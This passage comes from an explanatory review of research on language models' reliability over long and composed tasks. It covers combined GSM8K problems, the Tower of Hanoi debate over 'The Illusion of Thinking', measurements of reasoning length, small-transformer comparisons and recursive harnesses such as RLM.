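Hosseini and colleagues tested several explanations. Most models did about as well when the numbers in a GSM8K problem changed, which suggests that they hadn't memorised the answers. Some models solved the first problem less often when a second one followed it, even though the first doesn't depend on the second. This suggests that the extra text distracted them. Even when models solved the first problem correctly, they tended to do worse on the second than when they were given it alone.

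The check for memorised answers doesn't rule out too much training on single problems, and a further experiment suggests that such training can lower accuracy on pairs. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K, its accuracy on both single problems and pairs rose for the first 100 steps. By step 400, accuracy on single problems had risen further but accuracy on pairs had dropped. A released model may have been trained similarly without anyone outside the company knowing.

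GPT-4o had almost no shortfall even in 2024, so newer models need harder tests. *R-Horizon* links existing problems into longer sequences in which later problems depend on earlier ones. *LongCoT*, a 2026 benchmark, has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each is short and has a checkable answer, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can manage the individual steps. Because the problems are short, a failure can't come from reading a long question, though the model's own reasoning becomes very long.

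Combining tasks can also cause errors when no task depends on another. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (October 2026) reports that models that reliably solved tasks one at a time made substantially more errors when a single prompt contained several. This was true of Claude Opus 5 as well as models with downloadable weights. The models wrote far fewer tokens for each task than when it was given alone, even though they had plenty of room left. They cut the tokens for every task by the same proportion, so tasks that need long solutions were affected most.

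A model may therefore also do worse on combined problems because it reasons less about each part, even if it has the necessary skills. Testers can check for this by recording how many tokens the model uses on each part. When the researchers grouped tasks by how much combining them reduced performance, the models used 43% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

### Puzzles of growing size

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, used four puzzles whose size the tester can set: the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing, Checker Jumping (making two rows of pieces change places) and Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks). The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each had 25 attempts per puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

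On small puzzles, versions that answered without long reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more until near the size where accuracy collapsed, then wrote less, although most were well below the token limit.

The replies about output limits and unsolvable river crossings, covered earlier, don't explain the failures on moderate-sized puzzles. Even when the prompt included a solution method, accuracy in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The Apple researchers see this as a weakness in following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and then made mistakes in carrying it out. The result fits both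 views, because instructions don't help a model that already knows the method. Part of the disagreement is about whether reliably carrying out a known method should count as reasoning.

*A model of errors in transformers* (January 2026) separates the size of the puzzle from the length of the answer. The puzzle always had ten disks, the prompt included a rule for choosing which disk to move, and the language model had to give only the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve matched a model in which small random errors accumulate. This supports Sinha and colleagues' explanation.

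It probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disk puzzle, so if the model was following the shortest solution, it failed earlier on the same sequence. This could be chance, as there were only 25 attempts per size, but otherwise the number of disks must have affected the error rate.

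Random sampling doesn't explain the collapse either. When R1 always picked the most probable token, it solved no eight-disk puzzles. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of them and none with nine disks.

Lawsen changed the form of the answer instead, asking for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The models could clearly state the method, but the Apple researchers point out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of generalisation. Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the scoring program accepted any valid one. The models may therefore have been attempting a much harder problem than the one being scored.

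### Results from newer models

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested models that could reason before answering. They measured how many numbers each model could look up and add in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could not complete more than six steps. The task measures length more than reasoning depth, because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of one after another, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Its steps are also simpler than those in the Apple puzzles, so these results don't show how far GPT-5 would get with the Tower of Hanoi.

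In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*). A program checked each solution and accepted only fully valid ones. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell sharply, often by more than 50%, past a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

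The sharp drops are good evidence that models released after the Apple study still had limits of this kind, but they give little support to the further conclusion that the models rely on "brittle, heuristic reasoning strategies". Utsho and colleagues expected real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But each extra disk doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so even a solver with a constant error rate per move fails abruptly. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Utsho and colleagues give the formula for this calculation and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

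OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so neither the 2025 nor the April 2026 thresholds should be read as current limits.

### Short tasks without written reasoning

In their October 2026 study, Altabaa and colleagues gave five released models many of the same tasks as their small trained transformers. Each prompt described the task in words and included three solved examples, and written reasoning was switched off. They counted a task as solved if at least one model scored 90% or more at size 128, after the correction for guessing. They left out tasks with a hidden rule about which positions matter, since a model can learn such a rule only through training.

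The released models solved two of the 17 remaining tasks, while the small transformers, trained and tested at the same size, solved six. The table shows the tasks that only one group solved and the one task that both solved.

| Task | Small trained transformers | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether all or any items in a list meet a condition | Solved | Solved |
| Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros | Solved | Not solved |
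| Looking up an item by its index | Solved | Not solved |
| Brackets nested to a limited depth (two tasks) | Solved | Not solved |
| Finding what followed the previous occurrence of a token | Solved | Not solved |
| Checking whether a graph contains a connection | Not solved | Solved |

A four-layer transformer can learn to compare the numbers of ones and zeros, so the basic design of transformers can't be why the released models failed. Altabaa and colleagues suggest tokenisation, training data and the effects of learning many tasks at once as possible causes. The comparison also favours the small models, which trained on one task at a time. The bracket tasks have an unusual answer format as well, in which the model must list every symbol that could come next at each position.

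Theories of transformers predicted these results poorly. The best, C-RASP, made 12 correct predictions out of 17, but predicting "hard" for every task would have given 15.

With written reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most tasks at sizes up to 128. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition and a version of the lookup task that combines three items. The main results therefore show what a released model can do in a single pass per token, which is not how people normally use these models on hard problems.

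### Testing the model or the whole system

Many people now use language models through a harness, software that decides what text each call to the model contains and what happens to the output. A harness can change what a length test measures. *LEAD* (2026) compares two ways of solving the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, both with the best strategy in the prompt and no outside tools. In one, the model works through the whole puzzle in a single growing text. In the other, each call contains only the current position, and the model gives one move and the resulting position.

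When each move is a separate call to the model, the software keeps track of the position between moves, so a puzzle of 1,000 moves becomes 1,000 one-move problems of about the same length. A correct solution would show that the model is extremely reliable at single moves, but not that it can keep track of a long solution by itself.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) let the model decide how to split the task. Their Recursive Language Model (RLM) harness stores a long input outside the main model's prompt. The main model writes code to search or divide the input, and the code can call further copies of the model on small pieces. To count how many of 10,000 messages are spam, the main model could write a loop that sends a few messages at a time to another copy and adds up the answers. The same loop would work for 100,000 messages.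 Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution", meaning that the input to each call is familiar to the model even if the whole task is new.

Qwen3-30B was trained with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, both inside harnesses and alone, and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model alone often did better in training but improved less on the longer versions. In the RLM harness, which can run code and call other copies of the model, scores on long versions closely tracked those on short ones. A harness that could run code but not call other copies also did well when a program could solve the task, such as following links in a graph, but struggled when a model had to read each piece of the input. Comparing the two harnesses separates the contribution of code from that of extra model calls.

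Results on other long-text benchmarks varied more. The table shows average scores on eight of them in November 2026. Qwen3.8-27B is the newer and stronger of the two models.

| Setup | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM harness, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM harness, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
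| RLM harness, SFT on synthetic tasks | – | 58.5 |

The harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's average by almost 16 points without changing its weights, but it made the weaker model worse until that model had further training. A tester who reported only the whole system's score could mistake a better harness for a better model. The gains in the last two rows also don't measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, because Claude Opus 5.5 designed the synthetic tasks after seeing separate examples from the same benchmarks, so that the same strategies would work on both.

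A final experiment shows that a harness doesn't automatically make a model good at combining tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that the model in the last row, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time. They then put random sets of four in sequence, so that the model had to solve each task to receive the next, with two attempts at each. At 97.5% per task, it should have completed about 90% of the sequences even with one attempt at each, but it completed 55.2%. The true success rate per task may be a little below 97.5%, because the researchers picked tasks the model had done well on, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

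By default, the main model worked through all four tasks in one growing text, so the harness no longer kept the model's input familiar. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system lowered the completion rate to 47.2%. Training the model to pass them on raised the rate to 77.5%.
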